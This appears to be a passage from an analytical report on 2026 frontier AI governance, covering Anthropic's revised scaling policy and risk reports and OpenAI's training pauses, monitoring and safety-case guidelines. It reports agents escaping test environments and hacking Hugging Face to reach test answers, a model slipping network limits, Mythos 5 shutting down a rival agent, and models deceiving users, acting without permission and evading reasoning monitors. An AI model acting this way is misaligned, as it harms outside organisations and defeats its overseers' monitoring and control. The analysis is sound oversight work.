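Two researchers at the AI Futures Project object that regulators can't judge models one by one because nobody knows how to reliably determine how dangerous a new model is. They think government approval could make a dangerous model look safe. From the opposite political direction, Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) argues that the outside evaluators are too close to Anthropic and its funders to be independent, so compulsory evaluation would give Anthropic influence over its rivals. The article doesn't show that Anthropic controls the evaluators' findings, but a law that gave evaluators this much power would need strict rules on conflicts of interest.

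Bullock liked Amodei's essay but doubted that Anthropic would lobby for its principles, since the only federal bill he had seen the company support included none of them. The principles had not yet been drafted as a bill.

### Uniform federal rules or stronger state laws

Federal preemption means that a federal law overrides state laws. Matt Schruers, who leads a trade group for technology companies, argues for it in Keith (2026), *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. He says that states may define AI products differently or impose conflicting requirements, and that smaller businesses may leave states where compliance is too difficult. His group estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly because faster AI adoption would increase tax revenue. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the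 Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on the group's assumptions.

The argument is stronger for AI rules in general than for frontier safety. Schruers's example of a conflict is that some laws require websites to verify users' ages but restrict the personal data they could use to do so. California's and New York's frontier laws cover the same few very large developers and ask for similar documents. A company could meet both reporting deadlines by following the shorter one.

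Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, makes a better argument in a reply quoted by thezvi in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He says preemption should be narrow and should come in exchange for a national policy that is stronger and broader than states can achieve individually. Federal law already takes precedence in nuclear safety and for high-risk medical devices. This trade could make sense because the states with frontier laws can't easily supply the classified knowledge needed to judge some weapons risks.

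The effect of federal preemption of state AI laws depends on what Congress puts in their place. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's federal proposal specified preemption far more fully than it did thresholds, measurement methods or the institutions that would assess models. A law like that would remove state rules immediately, but the federal rules replacing them might take years to work. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* recommends that states keep their full authority until a strong federal system is operating.

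State lawmakers also object to losing the power to respond to new dangers. In June, 203 of them from 42 states signed a letter against the proposed three-year freeze. One signer, Utah Republican Doug Fiefia, said in December that "three years is a lifetime in AI." By the time he signed, his own frontier safety bill had died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

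Trahan's revised bill and Amodei's essay both support a federal floor that states could exceed. This would protect stronger state laws, but someone would have to decide which laws are stronger. That is easy with reporting deadlines, since 72 hours is stricter than 15 days. It is much harder to tell whether a yearly audit by a firm the state chooses protects people better than a federal law that places evaluators inside the company. A developer that disliked the state's audit law could ask a court to rule that it is not stronger.

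## Anthropic's move from pause commitments to published risk reports

Anthropic changed its voluntary commitments while lawmakers were debating what developers should have to prove. In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it promised not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk at an acceptable level. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, limited that promise to a few situations that depend on what competitors do. Anthropic now commits to publishing its safety goals and, every three to six months, a risk report in which it argues for its assessment of how dangerous its models are.

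The company had already replaced many of the policy's fixed rules with arguments. The 2023 version required tests every three months and aimed for a sixfold safety buffer. A year later, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late, that some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, and that it had not designed its tests in one subject area to establish the buffer. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk and concluded that the policy needed more flexibility. Version 2.0, in October 2024, extended the interval between tests to six months and dropped the sixfold figure because nobody could confidently predict the right buffer. Anthropic would now make an "affirmative case" that a model was far enough below each threshold, instead of running tests specified in advance.

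If Anthropic couldn't make the case, as happened with Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it still had to apply the next set of safeguards or hold the model back.

### Why Anthropic withdrew the promise

Anthropic had hoped that when a model reached a threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act, but it found the thresholds far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't show whether the risk is low or high. Laboratory trials take so long that stronger models are available by the time the trials end. Anthropic could take precautions based on such evidence but couldn't make a strong case for others to do the same. Meanwhile, American politics had turned towards competitiveness and economic growth.

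Some of the safeguards that future models might need were also beyond any one company. RAND, an American research institute, describes a security level called SL5 that would stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable hacking organisations. Anthropic cites RAND's view that reaching SL5 is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would undermine their purpose.

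Anthropic also argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the one that paused could no longer do useful safety research. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

The argument about competitors is serious, since a pause that hands the lead to a reckless company could increase the total risk. The argument from ambiguous tests is weaker, because a developer that can't tell whether its model is dangerous has more reason to keep a rule that forces it to be careful. The old rule had worked in that situation with Opus 4. Anthropic says the ASL-3 safeguards came at a reasonable cost, so the company gave up the promise before it had become very expensive to keep.

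thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic broke promises on which many people had relied when making important decisions. Because Anthropic can change the new policy at any time, thezvi regards it as a plan rather than a set of commitments. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, is more favourable, on the grounds that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't follow in practice. But GovAI worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

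### When Anthropic still promises to delay

Version 3 separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and the two can differ greatly. For models that could replace the world's leading specialists in designing biological or chemical weapons, Anthropic recommends that every developer show that even well-funded groups would gain no significant help from using or stealing the model. This would probably require security close to SL4, the level below SL5. Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use, and to advise policymakers on detecting such threats.

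The remaining promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models and depend on the competition:

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will very soon have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can strongly argue that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
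| Strong evidence shows that all competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make strong arguments for their safety | Match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay until it can |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

None of these covers the situation that originally worried Anthropic, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it hasn't promised to.

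A model is highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automated research. Doubling the speed means making two years' progress in one. If effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year (threefold from more computing power, multiplied by threefold from better algorithms), it would have to grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in that year.

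Anthropic has found this threshold hard to define. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its former rate without AI tools, but the tools brought it back to that rate. The tools would have doubled the pace of research, but under a clarification from July 2026, Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed. Anthropic wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement, and progress that has held steady may well stay steady. That aim is reasonable, but it means AI could be doing much of the research before the promises in the table apply.

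The July clarification was part of the fourth amendment since February:

| Version | Effective date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clearer threshold for automated research; explicit statement that Anthropic may pause whenever it sees fit |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside reviews of risk reports and approves the choice of reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revised threshold for new biological and chemical weapons |
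| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Threshold for automated research revised again; Anthropic must disclose when it redacts a public risk report; only some staff, at least 200, must receive the unredacted version |

### The Frontier Safety Roadmap

Anthropic credits its old policy with pushing staff to finish safeguards on time. The Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy, is supposed to keep up that pressure. One goal is to keep central records of all critical development work and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models. Another is to build a red-teaming method that finds more jailbreaks than the hundreds of outsiders in Anthropic's bug bounty programme.

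The goals aren't binding. Anthropic grades its own progress and says it will try not to lower a goal simply because it can't reach it. By 2 April, it had achieved two of the goals by launching its "moonshot" research projects on security and writing an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards. These were modest achievements, since launching a research project is much easier than getting results from it. Anthropic then set more detailed goals for the projects.

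### The first risk report and its errors

Before version 3, Anthropic had to write a case about misalignment only if a model crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but ruling it out was becoming difficult and more subjective than Anthropic would have liked, so it published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), first published in February, made such analysis a regular practice.

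A risk report has to estimate the absolute risk that remains after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report. If the argument depends heavily on competitors' models being dangerous too, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it.

In February, Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research in any field was very low. METR (2026) reviewed that section of the risk report and found the evidence inadequate. When Anthropic summarised its small staff survey, it had counted one missing answer as a negative one. It had also overlooked the possibility of AI greatly accelerating AI research well before automating all of it.

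METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but for different reasons. Its own evaluations suggested that the model couldn't do the necessary research, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field since its release. Some of this evidence was available only because Anthropic had already released the model. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had had only the original report.

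Anthropic later found a separate error in the February report, which had omitted the platforms where contractors talk to models and give feedback, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Staff who examined transcripts found no clearly concerning misuse, and Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the gap had increased the real-world risk. But it also now thought other such gaps were more likely, and in August it raised its assessment of the February risk from "very low" to "low".

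The new policy did at least lead Anthropic to publish the correction. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi describes being sceptical of the reports at first but coming to appreciate them because Anthropic disclosed alarming information it could have kept to itself.

### The August argument about misalignment

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) focuses its misalignment assessment on Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2. The worry is that a model with harmful aims could sabotage important work in a way that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. For example, it might tamper with its successor's training or with the evidence staff use to judge whether that successor is safe.

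The argument starts with Claim 1, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harmful things without anyone noticing. It then deals separately with misalignment Anthropic knows about and misalignment it may have missed. Any misalignment it missed could be "context-dependent", appearing only in certain situations, or "pervasive", affecting the model's behaviour in general.

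Anthropic states these claims in words such as "unlikely" and "somewhat likely". Some invented percentages show how they might combine:

| Kind of misalignment | Anthropic's claims | Chance of catastrophe if nothing stops it | Chance that safeguards fail | Resulting risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low (Claim 2), and safeguards are likely to mitigate it (Claim 5) | 1% | 20% | 0.2% |
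| Unknown and context-dependent | Expected harm is low (Claim 4), and safeguards are likely to mitigate it (Claim 5) | 1% | 20% | 0.2% |
| Unknown and pervasive | It is very unlikely to exist in a severe form (Claim 3), and safeguards are somewhat likely to mitigate it (Claim 6) | 2% × 50% = 1% | 40% | 0.4% |

In the last row, 2% is the chance that pervasive misalignment exists, and 50% is the chance that it would then lead to catastrophe if nothing stopped it. The three risks add up to about 0.8%. Half of that comes from pervasive misalignment, even though it is very unlikely to exist, because Anthropic has less confidence in its safeguards against it. If the chance that it exists were 10% instead of 2%, the total would triple to 2.4%.

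An error in Claim 1 would be worse because it would affect several figures at once. A model good at concealment could hide its aims in tests and evade the safeguards. Suppose this raised the chance of pervasive misalignment to 10% and the failure rates of the safeguards from 20% to 60% and from 40% to 80%. The total would then be 5.2% (0.6% + 0.6% + 4%), more than six times the original figure. The hacking model's account checks and classifier had a similar weakness, since one false identity could defeat both.

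Claim 7 is that Anthropic has considered enough routes to harm, and Claim 8 is that there is little risk from people deliberately making a model misaligned. Claim 7 is especially hard to test because Anthropic can't measure how many routes everyone has overlooked, though it can list the ones it has considered and ask others to suggest more.

### How four weaker claims become "very unlikely"

To support Claim 3, Anthropic offers four arguments, none of which it presents as conclusive:

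- Experience with its earlier models suggests that severe pervasive misalignment is unlikely in the new ones.
- Its experience with training processes designed to be adversarial suggests that such misalignment is somewhat unlikely.
- The particular training that the new models received is somewhat unlikely to have caused pervasive misalignment.
- The results of its alignment assessment make severe pervasive misalignment unlikely.

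Separate pieces of evidence can reasonably add up to more confidence than any one of them provides. Imagine a reviewer who starts with a 50% suspicion that a model is misaligned, or odds of 1 to 1. Let evidence for "unlikely" cut those odds to a quarter, and evidence for "somewhat unlikely" cut them to a half. If the four pieces are independent, the odds become

1/4 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/64,

which is a probability of about 1.5%.

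But the arguments may not be independent. If Anthropic's tests can't detect a well-hidden aim, the earlier models would have looked safe for the same reason the new ones do. Counting the first and last arguments as one piece of evidence gives odds of 1/16, or a probability of about 6%. If all four arguments shared the same flaw, the odds would be only 1/4, or a probability of 20%. Someone has to judge how much the four arguments overlap, and that judgement matters as much as the strength of any one of them.

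Anthropic acknowledges that its models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and that their abilities or tendencies may change suddenly with scale. It also says that some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than expected, and that models may recognise tests more often than it thinks. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that the company is concerned that models could understand how staff monitor them, which would make it less certain that models can't exploit gaps in the monitoring.

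Anthropic raised its overall rating for misalignment risk from "very low" in February to "low" in August, according to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*. ITmedia connects the change to behaviour in tests designed to provoke problems. In one test, several Claude agents shared a workspace and competed for resources, and Mythos 5 shut down a rival agent. Anthropic had already said in April, when it assessed an earlier model, Mythos Preview, that the overall risk was very low but higher than for previous models, and that it would have to speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks low.

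### A safety case without a fixed limit

The August argument has much of the structure of a safety case. Anthropic breaks a conclusion about risk into smaller claims, gives evidence for them, names the models they cover and lists reasons for doubt. This follows from version 3, in which Anthropic stopped specifying safeguards for future models and said it preferred to describe the kind of argument a developer should make.

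The main difference is that the hacking model's safety case had to show that the added losses would stay below a limit set in advance, while Anthropic's policy calls for an estimate of the risk and an explanation of whether the benefits justify it. The rise in the rating from "very low" to "low" didn't cross any limit that required the company to act. The policy also doesn't specify how much benefit would justify a "medium" risk.

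A nuclear operator also needs approval of its safety case before it can run a plant, whereas a risk report describes models that Anthropic is already using or selling. Anthropic doesn't publish a report with each new model, but it must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. If it departs from the safeguards described in a report, it must track and disclose noteworthy changes, and should try to ensure that lasting ones don't significantly increase the risk.

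Version 3 requires outside review only when the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests it, or when a risk report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits so much that readers can't judge the conclusion. The August report includes Claude's own review of the misalignment assessment. Claude's approval is weak evidence that Claude models don't hide their aims, though an AI reviewer may well find mistakes that people miss.

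### METR's reviews of the August report

METR reviewed the August report, though the policy didn't require a review. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* summarizes METR's response as questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk is low.

The conditions of the reviews varied. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight. They relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could check its reasoning more easily than its facts. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during the publication process. By contrast, a formal outside reviewer under version 3 would face no restrictions on what it could publish except to protect confidential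 information.

METR had much better access for the section on automated research, including a private version of the report and extensive unpublished data. The section needed this access because Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier reports. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements in its models' abilities.

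METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low. But it said the models might plausibly have crossed the early warning threshold by then. These findings are compatible because an early warning is supposed to come before the risk is high. Anthropic's promises to delay depend on how far its models have gone towards automating AI research, so the company and a well-informed reviewer can agree about current risk but disagree about how soon those promises might apply.

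### Amodei's case for slowing down

Some critics doubt that Anthropic would slow down when it mattered. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin, whom thezvi quotes, listed version 3 among his reasons for concern, along with Anthropic's heavy spending on computing power to accelerate AI research. Amodei replied with examples of costly decisions the company had made for safety or on principle, including its delay of Mythos and its strict filtering of biological requests. These examples are better evidence than stated good intentions, but they don't show what the company would do if it might lose the lead by delaying.

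In the November essay that set out his five principles for legislation, Amodei argued that developers need to slow down enough to get through a dangerous period safely. He rejected stopping or pausing AI development altogether, which he considers infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

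The essay was a partial return to acting alone. In February, Anthropic had said it couldn't commit unilaterally to the standards it recommended for the industry. By the end of November, it had begun working with evaluators embedded in the company, and Amodei said it had taken first steps towards following his principles voluntarily, which he hoped to formalise over time. Formal rules would matter because the July version of the policy allows Anthropic to slow down but doesn't require it to do so in a close race with a careless competitor.

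## OpenAI's incidents of 2026 and its turn to safety cases for training

OpenAI paused the training of its best models twice in 2026, both times after models under test or in training had reached the internet without permission. The company's Preparedness Framework mainly covered the decision to release a model, so OpenAI began writing rules for the period before release. In September it said these rules should eventually amount to safety cases.

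### The attack on Hugging Face

In mid-July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents when they left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents*, the agents were trying to get the test answers. METR investigated and found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack. It thought they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked.

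Nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face, and OpenAI wasn't monitoring the one that escaped. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had intruded on the systems of three organisations during testing. The Straits Times' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* reports that after these incidents, more than 1,000 technology workers signed a petition asking the American government to support a coordinated slowdown.

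By early October, OpenAI had notified over 100 institutions about rogue agents, according to The News' *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. California sued the company in November, and the state's attorney general said that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 showing a "loss of control", as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports. The count of 80 comes from the plaintiff, and neither figure measures how much damage the agents did.

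### Astra and the August pause

On 7 August, OpenAI decided it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published on 18 August, cites this finding and the Hugging Face attack as the two developments that led to OpenAI's changes.

By then, OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In this kind of training, a model attempts many tasks, and the process strengthens the behavior that earned high scores. If the tasks involve running code or using other software, the model is already acting in the world to some extent while it learns.

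OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold while staff used smaller runs to gather evidence about the model's behaviour. The company also suspended research jobs in which frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access, and assessed each job before letting it resume. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that some Astra work met the new security standards, but a significant number of jobs remained paused.

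This tested the framework's strictest rule, which called for halting development of a Critical model until OpenAI had worked out suitable safeguards. OpenAI halted only part of the work. That fits the rule if the August standards were the missing safeguards, but OpenAI itself decided whether they were. It restarted the large run on 28 August and confirmed on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical level, the first of its models to do so. Two days later, it began releasing Astra to selected customers.

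### What the monitoring costs

Before the attack, OpenAI monitored its frontier reinforcement learning and its riskier internal uses of models. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, it extended the monitoring in August to all reinforcement learning and all evaluations with tools. Classifiers examine the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which review the model's actions and its available reasoning.

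OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of a concern arising. If the alert suggests a serious breach, staff are supposed to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. If both steps take the full time, an agent could keep acting for an hour, long enough for 360 actions if it takes one every ten seconds.

OpenAI estimated that this monitoring adds 20% to the computing power used for the inference it covers (inference means running a model, not adjusting its weights). Constantin calls this "a fifth of the machine, spent watching the machine", which is slightly too high, because 20 units of monitoring for every 100 units of monitored inference is one sixth of the combined 120. If monitored inference made up half of a company's computing, monitoring would add 10% to the total.

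OpenAI said that the new security requirements had caused "significant costs and delays" to frontier research. The delays may well have been the larger cost, though OpenAI put no figure on them. Mia Glaese, its head of research, said the company would meet higher safety standards even when they affected the pace of internal development.

### The second escape and a cancelled release

On 20 September, a research model in training bypassed OpenAI's network restrictions and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家, a Chinese technology news site. The model had queried a public chatbot, which is far less serious than the attack on Hugging Face. But the escape came a month after OpenAI had described how it was hardening its research systems. If a developer argues that its containment works because testers have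 found and closed the gaps, it should therefore expect people to doubt that the testers found them all.

A week later, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model did worse than GPT-6 Astra on alignment tests. She said it wasn't always honest with users about what it had done, and it would go ahead with a task without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

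OpenAI said this model was separate from the training pause, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, described the cancellation as the normal course of business. Still, OpenAI withheld a finished model because of how it behaved, while the levels in its framework mostly concern what a model can do. The company hopes to train the same base model further and use it for later versions.

### Harm before release

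The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework did not require most safeguards until release. For models below the Critical level, it required only security controls during development. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework two months before the attack. The processes in that framework applied to released models and only "in some cases" to internal ones, where the risk was that a model might circumvent oversight.

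The victim in July was not a customer, and no customer had targeted it. The safeguards for the imaginary hacking model would not have helped, because they worked by keeping criminals from opening accounts, and an agent that attacks a hospital during its own evaluation doesn't need an account. The developer's estimate of added losses also left out this kind of harm, because it counted losses only from the day of release.

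Thresholds are also awkward here because a developer normally tests a model to find out which safeguards it needs, but measuring hacking ability requires giving the model tools and letting it try to hack, so the safeguards for the test must be in place before the result is known. OpenAI relied on a guess about the model's ability, and the guess was too low. A more cautious approach is to assume that each new model is more capable than the last and relax the controls only when the results allow it. OpenAI's August rule partly does this by covering every model at or above Sol's level.

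Shevlane and colleagues warned in 2023 that testing could itself do harm. But Anthropic's first policy treated theft of the model weights as the main danger during training. In August 2026, OpenAI wrote that building and testing models inside the company gets riskier as their abilities improve, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*.

### The guidelines of 28 September

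OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on the day it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. In the paper, OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a full safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls a full safety case an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that the new abilities that emerge with each generation of models make it hard to be as rigorous as aviation or nuclear power.

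The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. The Indian Express notes that they exclude internal and external deployment, so a model that behaved well in training would still need a separate argument before staff used it on the company's own systems. For training, the evidence has to cover three technical areas.

*Alignment training* concerns the goals, or at least the behaviour, that a model learns. A common fault is reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to score well, such as exploiting a bug in the grader. Training that rewards this teaches the model to cheat. OpenAI wants people and AI agents to check training tasks for flaws that allow reward hacking, and graders to penalise attempts to exploit them. Developers should also measure how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set limits that would block further progress. Automated graders should not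 see the model's step-by-step reasoning, because training could then teach the model to write reasoning that scores well but is less useful for monitoring.

*Containment* concerns what the model can reach. The developer has to secure the isolated environment the model works in and the infrastructure underneath it. Red teams should attack these systems using versions of the model saved during training, after a safety analysis of that exercise. The developer also has to keep tamper-proof records of the agents' activity that investigators can trust.

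*Monitoring* has to catch nearly all known kinds of misbehaviour. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run should pause automatically. False alarms make this hard. If ten in a million agent sessions go seriously wrong, a monitor that catches 90% of those but also flags 0.1% of the harmless ones would produce nine real alerts and about 1,000 false ones per million sessions. Staff who see a hundred false alarms for every real one will be tempted to dismiss them all, so a second stage of checking matters as much as the first.

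### Dissent and vetoes

The guidelines also cover how to use the evidence. 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that someone from another team would look for flaws in the safety case and write a dissent report with an independent estimate of the risk. The training team would have to answer this report. The case would then go to senior leaders, including the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any of them could veto the training run.

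Internal oversight bodies could read the case, and auditors would get enough access to check it. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, undermined the case, OpenAI would start a prepared plan to pause every affected run. After a serious incident, researchers would experiment on the training process to find the cause. The company would notify affected outsiders quickly and publish the findings when the investigation ended.

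凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) adds that performance reviews for the leaders responsible for a training run would take into account its safety case and any incidents. Developers should also be able to trace where they have used a misaligned model, for example to write training data or grade another model, because its faults could otherwise spread to its successors.

These commitments are specific, and several address old complaints about the frameworks. SaferAI's researchers had found, for instance, that companies kept too much discretion over when to halt. Giving each of three people a veto makes it easier to stop a run than requiring a vote would, but all three are senior managers with an interest in the company's success. thezvi would like the board and members of the technical staff to have vetoes too. He thinks the guidelines, if fully implemented, would be far better than current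 practice but would not add up to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. He also worries that they list only known dangers. He would count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even when safeguards stopped it.

Dissent reports depend on staff being willing to write them. In early October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, who then published an open letter asking the company to protect open discussion of safety and preserve its ability to monitor advanced models. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI replied that the researchers had broken its rules on handling sensitive information and that it had not dismissed them for raising concerns. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but even if OpenAI is, the dismissals may have made colleagues more cautious about what they put in writing.

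David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's launches and left at about the same time, thought the main problem was the culture. He wrote that AI companies weren't "nearly careful enough" and should have redundant protections against human error, as nuclear plants and busy airports do. He thought the rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. The guidelines can do little about that rush, though they can require a second reader for every safety case.

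Commentators also disagree about what such a case would have to prove. Sean Heelan, a security researcher whom thezvi quotes, said OpenAI's position was that reinforcement learning must happen and the company will try to minimise incidents. He thought the public would expect companies not to train until they can guarantee that training won't interfere with other businesses. thezvi would accept some expected damage if it were limited and OpenAI paid for it. These standards would give a safety case very different top claims. Evidence that incidents are rare and small might support the claim thezvi would accept, but not the guarantee Heelan described.

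### From training to release in three stages

By November, OpenAI was using the term "safety case" for documents that its researchers needed in order to work. On 9 November, it announced Control Room, a central system that can cut off a research job's access to a model. Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that every research job in which a model acts as an agent must be linked to an approved safety case. The job must identify itself whenever it requests output from the model, and Control Room can refuse the request. If Control Room fails, it blocks all such requests.

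A job stops producing output within 35 seconds of the instruction to stop it. But that instruction comes only after a person or a monitoring system has decided to intervene, and in August OpenAI was allowing up to an hour for that decision. A job can also pass Control Room's check for an approved safety case without anyone knowing whether the case is good.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out how the company handles a model from training to release. It fills part of the gap that the September guidelines left, because it includes deployment:

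| Stage | What the model can reach | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated systems without live internet access during training | Containment, with monitoring and a way to stop each job |
| Internal deployment | Whatever staff allow, which may include the internet, Slack, code and internal systems | Tests of alignment and close monitoring |
| External deployment | Customers and the tools they connect | Safeguards against both misuse and misalignment on a large scale |

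A model has to pass a safety review to move to the next stage. The Safety Advisory Group, the company leaders who already advise on releases, may review these decisions, though which ones is left open. A board committee oversees them. The September guidelines are more definite about reinforcement learning runs because they name people who can each veto a run.

The order of the stages makes sense because the possible damage grows with what the model can reach. The move to internal deployment probably deserves the most attention. IT之家 reports that OpenAI relies more on alignment and real-time monitoring from then on, and watches particularly for leaked data and attempts to get around security restrictions. Much of the evidence that a model is ready comes from training, where it had no live internet access and may have detected that it was being tested.

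The post describes a faster response during training than the August rules did. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, it stops the job automatically, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). If the monitoring works, there is no wait for a human decision when a model reaches the internet, as happened in both July and September.

### What outsiders can check

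OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a completed safety case for a training run, and no outsider has reported checking one. So far, OpenAI's own staff have approved the safety cases. Since every agentic research job needs one, many jobs presumably share a case, and some cases may be little more than a record of the controls in use. Publishing even one heavily redacted example would resolve much of this uncertainty.

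The first outside reviews were to address narrower questions. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations that would work inside the company and complement its safety cases. Among them, METR would assess alignment and monitoring, focusing on the largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce would look for weaknesses in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire would study models' internal workings during training.

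Apollo Research's assignment comes closest to checking part of a safety case. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists the four claims its team of six will assess over four months:

- Training didn't give the models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests and red teaming don't bring out such behaviour.
- The models haven't attempted it during internal use.
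- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

The third claim depends heavily on the fourth, because nobody can count attempts that went unnoticed. If monitors would catch 30% of attempts, they would have a 70% chance of missing a single attempt but only about a 3% chance of missing every one of ten independent attempts. A record with no detected attempts would then be good evidence against frequent subversion but poor evidence against a rare, well-chosen attempt.

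The fourth claim may also get harder to support. In the November system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI reported that the model was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring of its reasoning in some tests, and showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi concludes that such monitoring has lost, or will soon lose, much of its value where it matters most. He accepts, however, that monitors that see both reasoning and actions can still catch some attempts.

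Apollo will publish two reports, but the arrangement drew criticism before either came out. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information but can't demand redactions just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm it.

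In September, Altman had promised outsiders access like an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to staff and none can read the company's internal Slack messages. HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* also reports OpenAI's reply that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Slack access matters because staff are more likely to mention a shortcut to each other than in a safety case.

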